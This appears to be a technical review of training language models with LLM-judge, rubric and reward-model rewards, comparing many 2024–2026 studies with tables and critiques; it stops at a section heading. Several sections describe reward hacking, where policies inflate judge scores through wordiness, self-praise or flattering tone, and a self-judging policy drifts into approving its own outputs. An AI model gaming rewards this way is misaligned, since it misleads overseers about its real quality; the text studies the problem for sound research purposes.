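In pairwise judging, the judge compares two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Trainers can use its verdicts directly as preference pairs for DPO or to train a reward model. The order of the two outputs can affect the verdict, so careful trainers run each comparison in both orders and set aside the pairs on which the verdicts differ. Comparing every pair in a group of eight outputs takes 28 comparisons, or 56 with the swap.

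Numeric scoring takes only one call per output. The judge gives a mark, often from 1 to 10, and the trainer rescales it to a reward between 0 and 1. But that single mark has to cover every quality of the answer, so a correct but dull answer and a lively one with a mistake can both get a 7.

A rubric splits the question up. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each prompt its own list of $k$ criteria. For each one, the judge decides whether the output meets it ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$), and the reward is the weighted share:

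$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues set the weight $w_j$ to 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. A rubric for the pens question might treat the right price as essential, an explanation of the packs and simple wording as important, and an everyday example as optional. Bare would meet only the price criterion and score 1.0 out of 2.7, or 0.37. Warm would meet all the others and score 0.63 despite its wrong price. Bare would overtake it only if the price had a weight above 1.7. The judge can also read the whole rubric and give one overall mark, which worked better than fixed weights in their experiments.

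Training on a model's verdicts goes back at least to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A language model compared pairs of answers using a short list of written principles, and its choices were used to train a preference model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces rubric rewards to this method, although its principles were the same for every prompt. In 2024, researchers at Meta had the policy judge its own outputs and called the result a self-rewarding language model.

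### What a rubric adds

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written grading criteria, and tested it on 1,000 others. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards.

| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7 |
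| Rubric that a model wrote from the prompt | 32.0 |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric improved results by about 8 points over having it score responses with neither. Basing the rubric on a reference answer added another 4 points, and the model-written rubrics then worked about as well as those written by physicians.

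HealthBench favours rubric training, both because it is itself a rubric test and because GPT-4o-mini also graded the results. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is a more independent check. The best rubric method beat plain marks by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, asked GPT-4o to choose the better of two responses in 350 difficult pairs. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with rubrics it had written from the prompts alone. Rubrics it wrote after seeing sample responses raised its accuracy to 66.8%. On a second test, made up of human preferences, rubrics written this way left it slightly less accurate than it was with no rubric.

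The remedy was to keep refining the list. Whenever more than two of eight sample responses met a criterion, a model split it into narrower ones, since a criterion that most responses meet does little to distinguish them. The procedure also removed criteria that favoured a weaker model's responses and gave overlapping criteria less weight. Accuracy rose to 73.3% on the difficult pairs and from 67.1% to 73.7% on the human preferences.

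*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence that a judge's checklist can train a skill, because a program graded the results. The team trained Cohere's Command R7B model on prompts containing the kinds of written constraint that IFEval tests. One language model turned each prompt into a checklist, another marked it, and the reward was the share of items the output satisfied. Training on this reward raised the IFEval score from 73.9% to 85.0%, compared with 88.9% for training with the exact rule-based checker. The judge therefore produced about three-quarters of the checker's gain without access to its rules.

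That result depended on a capable judge. When the untrained policy was the judge instead, with the same checklists, the score after 200 updates was 73.8%, no better than at the start. The source of the checklists also affected the score. With the strongest judge, checklists from DeepSeek-R1 led to 84.0% and those from the untrained policy to 81.0%.

Splitting the verdict into yes-or-no items also reduces noise. If a judge's errors on $K$ items are independent, the variance of the average verdict is at most $1/(4K)$. For eight items that is about 0.03, compared with up to 0.25 for a single yes or no. But real errors are often correlated, and averaging can't correct a judge that is consistently lenient. Partial credit can also reward useless outputs, since an output that meets seven of eight requirements earns 0.875 even if missing the eighth makes it useless.

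### When the policy is its own judge

Self-judging avoids running a second model, and it may be the only choice when no stronger judge exists. Dash and colleagues tried it with the same checklists, and the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 updates.

A policy with a separate judge can raise its reward only by changing its outputs, but when the two share parameters, an update can also raise the reward by making the judge more lenient. Dash and colleagues attribute the fall to this drift, which ends with the judge approving nearly everything. The confidence rewards had a similar problem, since all their evidence also came from the model being trained.

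Several additions made self-judging stable. The model also practised judging examples with known labels and examples from its own recent outputs, a penalty discouraged it from approving outputs that had failed overall, and each item received eight votes. After 100 updates the IFEval score was 77.0%, a modest gain of 3 points compared with 11 from an outside judge. The labelled examples may account for much of this gain, since the untrained policy had produced no gain when used as a separate judge.

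### Better at chat, worse at constraints

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) give the broadest account of which skills a preference-based reward improves in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in both base and instruction-tuned versions, to write a chain of thought before answering. Then they trained the models with GRPO on about 7,500 prompts from real users. A reward model trained on human preferences scored the final answer but not the reasoning.

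The table gives the change in points over the GRPO stage, excluding the effect of earlier fine-tuning. In WildBench, a judge compares the model's answers to 1,024 real requests with GPT-4's answers, and scores run from −100 to 100. In Creative Writing v3, a judge scores story chapters. MMLU-Redux tests general knowledge, PopQA tests facts about famous and obscure subjects, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles.

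| Benchmark | Scorer | Llama base | Llama instruct | Qwen base | Qwen instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Judge | +39.7 | +36.1 | +19.0 | +27.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Judge | +22.6 | +24.2 | +20.1 | +16.8 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | Judge | +9.4 | +13.4 | +8.5 | +9.9 |
| Creative Writing v3 | Judge | +5.8 | +5.6 | −3.8 | +4.6 |
| MATH500 | Answer match | +0.6 | +4.6 | +1.4 | +2.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | Answer match | +0.6 | −0.6 | +5.2 | +11.0 |
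| PopQA | Answer match | −0.2 | +1.5 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| ZebraLogic | Answer match | +0.8 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −1.5 |
| IFBench | Rules | −1.4 | −2.7 | +0.7 | −1.7 |
| IFEval | Rules | −19.6 | −15.2 | −9.6 | −6.3 |

Chat scores rose a great deal for all four models, and creative writing improved for three. Mathematics improved slightly, factual recall hardly changed, and the models became much worse at following written constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues found nearly the opposite with rule-based rewards, which improved constraint following but made chat worse.

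Bhaskar and colleagues blame the reward model for the losses on IFEval, since a model trained on general preferences may not detect whether an answer has avoided commas. Dash and colleagues' results fit that explanation, because their judge used a checklist that included each constraint, and IFEval scores improved. But their prompts also contained many such constraints, so the reward may not be the only reason for the improvement.

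The choice of reward model also mattered. With an older reward model, the Llama base model's average over the three chat tests rose only from 11.5 to 14.8, whereas it reached 35.4 with the original and 39.0 with a newer one. The researchers conclude that a strong reward model can preserve other skills while improving chat. Their figures don't quite support this, since the MMLU-Redux score fell from 61.1% to 47.7% with the newer reward model.

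Nearly all of the large gains come from tests that an LLM judge scores, so it matters whether people agree with the judges. In a blind comparison on 50 WildBench prompts, human raters chose the Llama model that reasoned first 62% of the time over one trained the same way without reasoning. With so few prompts, that result could easily be due to chance. The comparison also didn't include the model from before reward training, so it supports using reasoning more than it supports using the reward.

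### Longer answers that people like less

The main objection to these gains is that judges and reward models favour long answers. Human ratings are the best test of it, and Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, collected some. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on about 29,500 prompts, including simple explanations and general instructions, using one of four rewards:

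- **ROUGE-L** finds the longest sequence of words that the output shares with a reference answer.
- **BERTScore** compares the two texts by the numerical representations that a language model gives their words, so synonyms count.
- **A general reward model** with 3 billion parameters, trained on preference pairs, scores the output without seeing a reference answer.
- **PrefBERT**, a model with 150 million parameters, reads the reference answer and the output and predicts a rating from 1 to 5. It learned from about 19,000 rated examples.

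GPT-4 then rated the outputs on the full test set. Human annotators rated outputs for 150 of the prompts, 50 from each of three datasets, using the same criteria. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter models:

| Training | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
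| General reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

GPT-4 narrowly ranked the policy trained with the general reward model first, but the annotators ranked it below the starting model and complained that it was wordy. The policy's outputs had reached the 1,024-token limit by the sixtieth update. GPT-4's instructions listed conciseness as a criterion, so asking a judge to value brevity isn't always enough to keep it from favoring wordy outputs.

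All four annotators co-wrote the paper. They didn't see which model had written each answer, but a 710-word answer is easy to recognise, and they had a stake in PrefBERT doing well. The published figures are also inconsistent. PrefBERT's policy has a human rating of at least 3.5 on each of the three datasets, so its overall rating of 3.36 can't be an average of them. The general reward model's policy is described in the text as second to last in human win rate, but its listed win rate is higher than the starting model's. The 0.8-point gap in ratings is large enough that wordiness probably did lower them, but the exact ranking is less certain.

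The experiment also does not show that PrefBERT's training data made the difference, because PrefBERT, unlike the general reward model, could compare each output with a reference answer. The responses in these datasets average 185 words, so a very long output would differ from most of them. But word-matching rewards lowered GPT-4's rating of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and to 2.47 with BERTScore.

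### How a small preference grows

A scorer with only a slight preference for length can produce a policy that writes too much. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely before training, and the scorer gives the longer one 0.05 more. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, full training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $e^{0.05/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.62. If $\beta$ is 0.001, the value that Bhaskar and colleagues used, the policy would write the longer answer almost every time.

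GRPO can further magnify the preference for longer answers. If four outputs earn 0.70, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.71, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as if the rewards had been 0, 0, 1 and 1. This is most likely when the outputs are equally good, because their rewards then differ only by length. After the update, the policy writes longer answers on average, the longest answer in the new group again earns the highest reward, and length keeps growing until the outputs hit the length limit or become bad enough to cancel the bonus.

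Bhaskar and colleagues demonstrated this with an invented preference, adding half a standard deviation to the reward whenever an output contained the word "absolutely". Without a chain of thought, the share of outputs containing the word rose from 3% to 19% after 70 updates and to 95% after 100. With a chain of thought, it reached 96% after 70 updates.

Length is a likely target for the same process. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that longer answers in preference data are often better, and that a reward model can represent length more easily than concision. Training then keeps increasing length even after longer answers stop being better. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), an earlier experiment by Singhal and colleagues found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement that chat models gained from a reward model.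 *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that GRPO with a reward model doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's Arena-Hard answers, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

Verbosity does not explain all of the gains in chat. Answers from Bhaskar and colleagues' models grew by about 170 words, but the models' AlpacaEval win rates, which are controlled for length, still rose by 17 to 24 points. Controlling for length raises the correlation between AlpacaEval's model rankings and human votes from 0.94 to 0.98, but it does not remove the effect of other features that both the judge and the reward model score highly.

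### Judges that share a blind spot

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with a rubric reward. Three leading models from different companies then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them.

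On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% was on errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can ramble or mislead. Adding claims raised the score, and some of the added claims were wrong.

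This model was trained with a strong judge, so careless marking was not the main problem. With a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, careless marking was a problem too. Mahmoud and colleagues had the other three models check each criterion for which the policy had newly earned credit. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% with the weaker judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

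The most common mistake was to give credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. For example, one item in Gunjal and colleagues' data requires an answer to calculate a full drug dose and then note the lower dose that is safe, and a lenient judge may give credit for the calculation alone. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. Each configuration had only one training run. The evidence about quality also comes from other models, so human readers might judge the long answers differently.

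*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes catching the problem during training by grading each output with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one judge is stricter, but a widening gap suggests that the policy is overfitting to the training judge.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of rewarding a flattering tone and self-praise in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with a normal rubric judge and added 0.5 to the reward whenever a second judge detected a chosen habit. On medical prompts, normal training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8% to 47.4%. The final score was only 36.1% when the model got a bonus for praising its own answer, and 43.2% when the bonus was for blessings and good wishes.

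Training on instruction-following prompts had a similar effect on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows written constraints. The score was 33.3% after normal training and 23.7% after training with the self-praise bonus. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers, the self-praising model scored higher, at 10.5% against 8.5% for normal training. A team that looked only at Arena-Hard would have picked the self-praising model, despite its lower IFBench score. This pattern did not appear in every case. The self-praising model trained on medical prompts did score lower on Arena-Hard, and the model trained on instruction-following prompts with a bonus for good wishes never learned to add them.

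In the six runs where the policy exploited the bonus, it generally did so sooner when the habit already tended to appear in good answers. This may partly explain why length is such a common target.

Self-praise can also grow without a bonus, let alone one as large and artificial as 0.5. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments with an ordinary reward model, the share of Llama's answers that praised themselves ("Here is a comprehensive response") rose by 22 percentage points with a chain of thought and by 11 without. The share that closed by inviting another question rose by 23 points with a chain of thought and by 18 without.

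### A judge that prefers short text

Length bias varies between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. An older model chose the right solution 84% of the time when it was verbose and only 50% when it was concise. Four newer models were 8 to 25 percentage points more accurate when the right solution was concise.

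Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, shows a policy picking up a judge's preference for brevity. The November 2026 study aimed to make a small Chinese model, with 0.6 billion parameters, write less formulaic short essays. The model wrote eight candidates for each of 32 prompts. An LLM judge compared pairs of similar length twice, with the order swapped, and Qian used the pairs with consistent verdicts directly for DPO.

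Training on 89 pairs took four and a half minutes and cut the repetition rate from 0.114 to zero. Confidence rewards tend to reinforce loops, but a judge treats them as bad writing, and repetition was the most common fault in this judge's comments. In 24 comparisons on prompts outside the training set, the trained model won 18, lost 2 and tied 4. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, barely changed.

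Qian then trained the model on 240 pairs, with more updates, and the median length of its essays fell to 75 characters. The prompts had asked for about 300, and the starting model wrote 237. The judge had chosen the shorter text in 68% of the pairs, and DPO has no way to separate naturalness from brevity within a single pair. Even the successful model had already shortened its essays to 151 characters.

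Matching the lengths in each pair more closely, to within 30 characters, still left the essays much shorter than the starting model's, perhaps because a conversational style tends to use fewer words. Adding a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen texts restored some of the length and kept most of the improvement in style.

The drop in repetition is reliable because a program measured it. The win rate is weaker evidence because the same judge model labelled the training pairs and decided the final comparisons. When Qian counted only the 16 comparisons between essays of similar length, the first trained model's win rate was 77% instead of 83%, so brevity alone doesn't explain the judge's preference. It is unclear whether Chinese readers would agree, because the study had too few human comparisons to detect anything but an overwhelming preference.

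## Does the reward or the training prompt decide which skills improve?

Pyatkin and colleagues' rule-based reward improved constraint following and made chat worse, while Bhaskar and colleagues' reward model did nearly the opposite. The rewards may not explain this difference, because the teams also trained on different prompts: Pyatkin and colleagues used requests full of written constraints, and Bhaskar and colleagues used ordinary requests from real users. Most comparisons between kinds of reward have the same problem, because rule-based rewards need prompts whose answers a program can check, while people training with a reward model usually want open-ended requests.

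The training prompts could easily affect which skills improve, separately from the reward, because a scorer can only reward differences that appear among the policy's attempts. Eight answers to a short sum differ in little except whether they are right, so a reward model that scores tone and detail finds few differences to reward. The same model can distinguish more among eight cover letters, which differ in many ways at once.

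Separating the effects of the reward and the training prompts requires changing one while holding the other fixed. Pyatkin and colleagues did this once, when they added a reward model on the same constraint prompts and recovered much of the lost chat quality. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed but compared likelihood rewards only with answer matching.

An early study, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), varied both the reward and the training prompts. It used PPO to train Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, pairing each of four reward models with each of three sets of prompts. The starting model scored 46% on GSM8K, a test of school-level math word problems. Training with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and GSM8K's own training questions raised the score to 62%. A 13-billion-parameter reward model gave worse results on math prompts than on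 the general prompts it had learned from. Targeted prompts therefore helped when the reward model could judge the answers to them. The experiment tested only reward models, so it can't show what a different kind of reward would have done.

### One speech model, two kinds of feedback

Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Align-SLM*, compared a likelihood reward with an LLM judge on the same training recordings. Their policy was TWIST, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that works on speech without any text. A tokenizer turns a recording into a sequence drawn from 500 sound units, and the model predicts the next unit. Given about three seconds of an audiobook, the model continued the recording five times. A speech recogniser transcribed each continuation, and Mistral 7B, a text model, scored the transcripts in one of two ways:

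- **Perplexity** measured how well Mistral predicted the continuation, given the text of the opening. This is a likelihood reward based on another model's probabilities for the policy's output.
- **The judge's score** was a mark from 1 to 5 that Mistral wrote when asked how likely and how meaningful the continuation was.

The researchers turned the scores into preference pairs and trained the policy with DPO. They used Mistral for both scores, so any difference comes from how they used the model rather than which model they chose.

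Perplexity has the weakness described earlier, that repeated phrases are easy to predict. The team therefore measured repetition with a score called auto-BLEU:

$$a = \frac{\text{number of two-word sequences that occur elsewhere in the same text}}{\text{number of two-word sequences in the text}}$$

"The pens cost the pens cost the pens cost" would score 1, because each of its two-word sequences recurs. Most real audiobook continuations scored below 0.1, so the team used 0.1 as the limit for a chosen output.

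The tests are scored from the speech model's own probabilities, without an LLM judge. The model assigns probabilities to two recordings and is right if it gives the better one the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. On sBLIMP, one recording is a grammatical sentence and the other an ungrammatical version. On sWUGGY, one is a real word and the other a made-up word that sounds similar. On the StoryCloze tests, the choice is between two endings to a short story. The wrong ending in T-StoryCloze comes from a random other story, so the model can choose correctly by topic alone. S-StoryCloze uses wrong endings that fit the story more closely.

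| Measure | Starting model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Perplexity pairs | Judge pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sBLIMP: grammar (%) | 56.8 | 56.9 | 58.9 | 58.1 |
| sWUGGY: real words (%) | 71.8 | 70.9 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| T-StoryCloze: topic (%) | 69.7 | 70.7 | 67.7 | 74.2 |
| S-StoryCloze: plausible ending (%) | 52.7 | 53.0 | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| Mistral's perplexity on the output | 114.9 | 116.3 | 52.1 | 100.5 |

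Perplexity training raised grammar by 2.1 points and lowered topic coherence by 2.0. Training with the judge, whose instructions mentioned relevance, raised grammar by 1.3 points and topic coherence by 4.5. Perplexity training more than halved the perplexity of the policy's speech, so it succeeded in optimizing the reward. Lin and colleagues suggest that training for low perplexity may focus too much on grammar and too little on meaning and relevance. One possible reason is that ordinary, well-formed sentences are easy to predict after almost any opening.

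However, the two arms differed in how they treated repetition as well as in the score. In the perplexity arm, the chosen output was the one with the lowest perplexity, provided that it passed the repetition limit, and the rejected output was the one with the highest. In the judge arm, a chosen output needed a mark of at least 3 and had to pass the limit, while a rejected output either had a mark of 1 or broke the limit. Judge training therefore directly penalized repetition. Perplexity training only avoided rewarding it, because a repetitive output would rarely have the highest perplexity of the five and so would rarely be rejected.

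The judge's thresholds also removed prompts on which no two continuations clearly differed. About 247,000 recordings yielded 39,566 pairs. The perplexity rule had no minimum gap, so it could make a pair from five continuations of nearly equal quality. Cleaner pairs may explain part of the judge's advantage. However, noisy pairs would normally weaken every effect, and perplexity had a larger effect on grammar than the judge did, though by only 0.8 points. The 6.5-point gap on topic is much harder to attribute to chance.

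Human listeners rated continuations from a larger, 7-billion-parameter version of the judge-trained model at 3.73 out of 5 for meaningfulness, up from 3.48 before training. They did not hear the perplexity-trained model.

### One reward for each quality of a spoken reply

Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, extended the idea, using four rewards and recordings of telephone conversations. Their model writes a text reply and then speaks it. They built a separate set of preference pairs for each reward: the reply's content (judged by an LLM), its sound quality, its intelligibility, and how well the emotion in the voice matched that in a human's reply. They trained one model on each set and two more on combinations of sets.

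| Measure | Before | Trained for this quality alone | All four rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's mark for content, 0 to 10 | 6.18 | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| Predicted sound quality, 1 to 5 | 2.16 | 3.06 | 2.85 |
| Word errors in recognised speech (%) | 6.1 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Emotion match, average rank (lower is better) | 2.29 | 1.98 | 3.00 |

Each reward improved the measure it targeted. Combining the rewards kept most of the gains and reduced word errors more than the intelligibility reward alone, but emotion match became worse than before training. Arora and colleagues suspect that the content judge encouraged safe, generic replies, which leave little emotion to express. For example, one trained model answered a story about a sister and a meatball sandwich with "Yeah, I know, I know."

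The researchers conclude that single rewards improve their targets selectively. This selectivity was partly built into the method, because the content reward trained only the text of the reply, while the other three compared different recordings of the *same* text and so could teach the model little about what to say. The published results also give each single-reward model's scores only on its own target, so they don't show how much the other qualities changed. All the results come from single training runs. They show that a scorer can direct training on fixed conversations, but they provide less evidence about rewards that compete over the same words.

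### Broader questions and better checkers

For written answers, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the prompts and the checker separately in *General-Reasoner*. They collected about 230,000 questions with short answers from educational websites, covering subjects from physics to finance. To remove broken and trivial questions, they had a strong model try each one eight times and discarded those it always or never got right. They also trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) to decide whether an answer matches the reference.

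They first compared the full set of questions with the mathematics questions alone. The last column averages seven mathematics tests. SuperGPQA contains graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines.

| Model and training questions | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 47.7 | 26.7 | 34.7 |
| Mathematics only | 56.9 | 29.8 | 49.1 |
| All subjects | 58.9 | 34.2 | 48.5 |
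| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 53.3 | 30.7 | 37.0 |
| Mathematics only | 64.8 | 35.6 | 48.6 |
| All subjects | 66.6 | 39.5 | 53.9 |

Training on broader questions helped, especially on SuperGPQA. But on MMLU-Pro, which covers law and history as well as science, training on mathematics questions alone produced more than four-fifths of the gain at both model sizes. Much of what the models learned was therefore not specific to mathematics.

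The second experiment kept the questions fixed and replaced the trained checker with a rule. Among answers that a strong model labeled correct, the trained checker accepted 78.7% and the rule accepted 22.2%. Yet after 120 updates, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro with the trained checker and 58.1% with the rule. The gap in mathematics was 0.4 points. This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which rejecting right answers shrinks the training signal but doesn't reverse it.

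That reassurance holds only if the policy has to answer. *TruthRL* (2025) trains models to decline questions they can't answer. Replacing its model-based checker with a rule made the policy decline the vast majority of questions. The rate of false answers fell from 19.4% to 3.6%, but the paper's overall truthfulness score also fell, from 37.2 to −3.6.

When the policy is allowed to decline, a checker that rejects right answers can make declining the better choice even on questions the policy would usually get right. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, and the policy is right 90% of the time. With a perfect checker, answering earns 0.8 on average. If the checker rejects half of the right answers, only 45% of answers pass, and the average falls to 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, which is less than the 0 for declining.

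### Crossing prompts with scorers

The most direct test comes from Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?* They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same PPO settings each time, using 5,000 prompts for 60 updates and no KL penalty. The prompts came from one of three pools:

- **Mathematics:** competition problems from the MATH training set, which a rule can check.
- **Web:** questions from *General-Reasoner*, with that project's trained checker.
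- **Chat:** open requests with no reference answer, such as a request for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

A reward model with 8 billion parameters could score outputs from any pool and was never given a reference answer. The two mathematics runs used the same prompts in the same order and differed only in the reward. The table shows all eight combinations, with the length-controlled win rate for AlpacaEval 2.

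| Prompts | Scorer | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
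| Mathematics and chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mathematics and chat | Checker, reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Web and chat | Checker, reward model | 77.6 | 11.4 | 81.1 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics scores hardly depended on the reward or the training prompts. MATH500 scores stayed between 77.6% and 81.0% in every run, including those trained on chat prompts, only 4.4% of which were about mathematics or statistics. Code scores improved about as much after training on mathematics as after training on chat.

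Chat quality depended on the combination of reward and training prompts. On mathematics prompts, replacing the checker with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. On web prompts, the same change added 12.7 points. With the reward model, moving from mathematics to chat prompts added 26.9 points. With checkers, moving from mathematics to web prompts added only 5.2 points, and some of that difference may come from the checker, which was not the same for the web prompts. Training on more data did not make up for the lack of a reward model either. The published *General-Reasoner* model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

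The explanation seems to be that a reward model can improve tone, structure and helpfulness only where the answers vary in those qualities. Answers to open requests, such as writing a cover letter, vary in this way more than answers to sums do. A checker that scores only the final answer doesn't reward those differences.

Yin and colleagues also varied the number of chat prompts. MATH500 had already reached 76.4% with 1,000 prompts, while AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.8% with 1,000 prompts to 46.4% with 3,000 and 61.2% with 5,000. Models trained on more prompts also received more updates, so the chat gains may come from longer training rather than more varied prompts.

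### Mixing the rewards, or using them in turn

A trainer who wants to improve both mathematics and chat could use one reward model for all prompts. Training with the reward model on an equal mix of mathematics and chat prompts did not lower the MATH500 score and kept most of the chat gain.

The mixture that used a checker for its mathematics half scored 81.0% on MATH500 and 14.1% on AIME. The researchers trained the single-reward mixture twice with different random seeds, and those runs scored 78.6% and 80.6% on MATH500 and 12.9% and 14.4% on AIME, so any gain from the checker may be chance. The loss on AlpacaEval 2 is clearer, since the mixture with a checker scored 46.5% and the two single-reward runs scored 52.5% and 54.0%. The checker itself may not have harmed chat, because the researchers also divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring the two rewards to a similar scale, which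 may have weakened the reward model's influence.

The other option is to train with one reward and then the other, which doubles the training:

| First stage, then second | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with checker, then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Web with checker, then chat | 80.0 | 14.2 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat, then mathematics with checker | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
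| Chat, then web with checker | 79.6 | 12.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the order of the training stages determines which gains last. The evidence for this is modest, because all four sequences reached at least 79.6% on MATH500 and 78.7% on Arena-Hard, and only AlpacaEval 2 varied much. Chat quality fell only from 61.2% to 60.4% after a full stage of checking web answers, so training with a checker doesn't always erode the skills it leaves unrewarded. A stage of mathematics lowered chat quality by 9 points. The prompts in the second stage, and perhaps its checker, affected how much of the earlier skill remained.

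Training on chat second gave only about 50% on AlpacaEval 2, while the same stage gave 61.2% when it started from the untrained model. The reason for this gap is less clear. Checker training may have made the policy's outputs less varied, giving the reward model less to choose between, but the team did not test this.

### Other models and another judge

The same pattern appeared in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. MATH500 scores ranged from 79.2% to 82.4%, while AlpacaEval 2 scores ranged from 32.5% for web prompts with a checker to 63.6% for chat prompts with the reward model. The larger model's results also weaken one of the study's smaller claims, that a checker still helps most on the hardest mathematics. On AIME, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 14.3% after training on mathematics with a checker and 11.7% after training on chat, but the 8-billion-parameter model scored 13.5%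 after the mathematics training and 15.7% after the chat training.

The researchers also trained the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B. Training with the reward model raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 20.8% to 29.9% with mathematics prompts and to 35.1% with chat prompts. Training with checkers raised it to only about 23%. The MATH500 score changed little in any run, starting at 43.6% and ending between 42.6% and 47.8%.

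Code was a small exception to the claim that the scorer doesn't matter for checkable skills. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, all three models scored between 2 and 6 points lower after chat training with the reward model than after either checker run.

Because a reward model and an LLM judge may share preferences, the team rescored three of the 4-billion-parameter models with a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The new scores were much lower, but the chat-trained model still ranked first. Its lead over the model trained on mathematics with a checker shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. Part of the original gap may therefore be due to the first judge's preferences.

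Length explains less of the chat-trained model's lead. Its AlpacaEval answers were longer, with a median of 729 tokens compared with about 440 for the checker runs, but it still led 77.0% to 62.8% on Arena-Hard with style control, which corrects for length and formatting. No people rated these answers, and earlier experiments with verbose models showed that human readers can disagree sharply with automatic judges.

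### Why mathematics barely noticed the scorer

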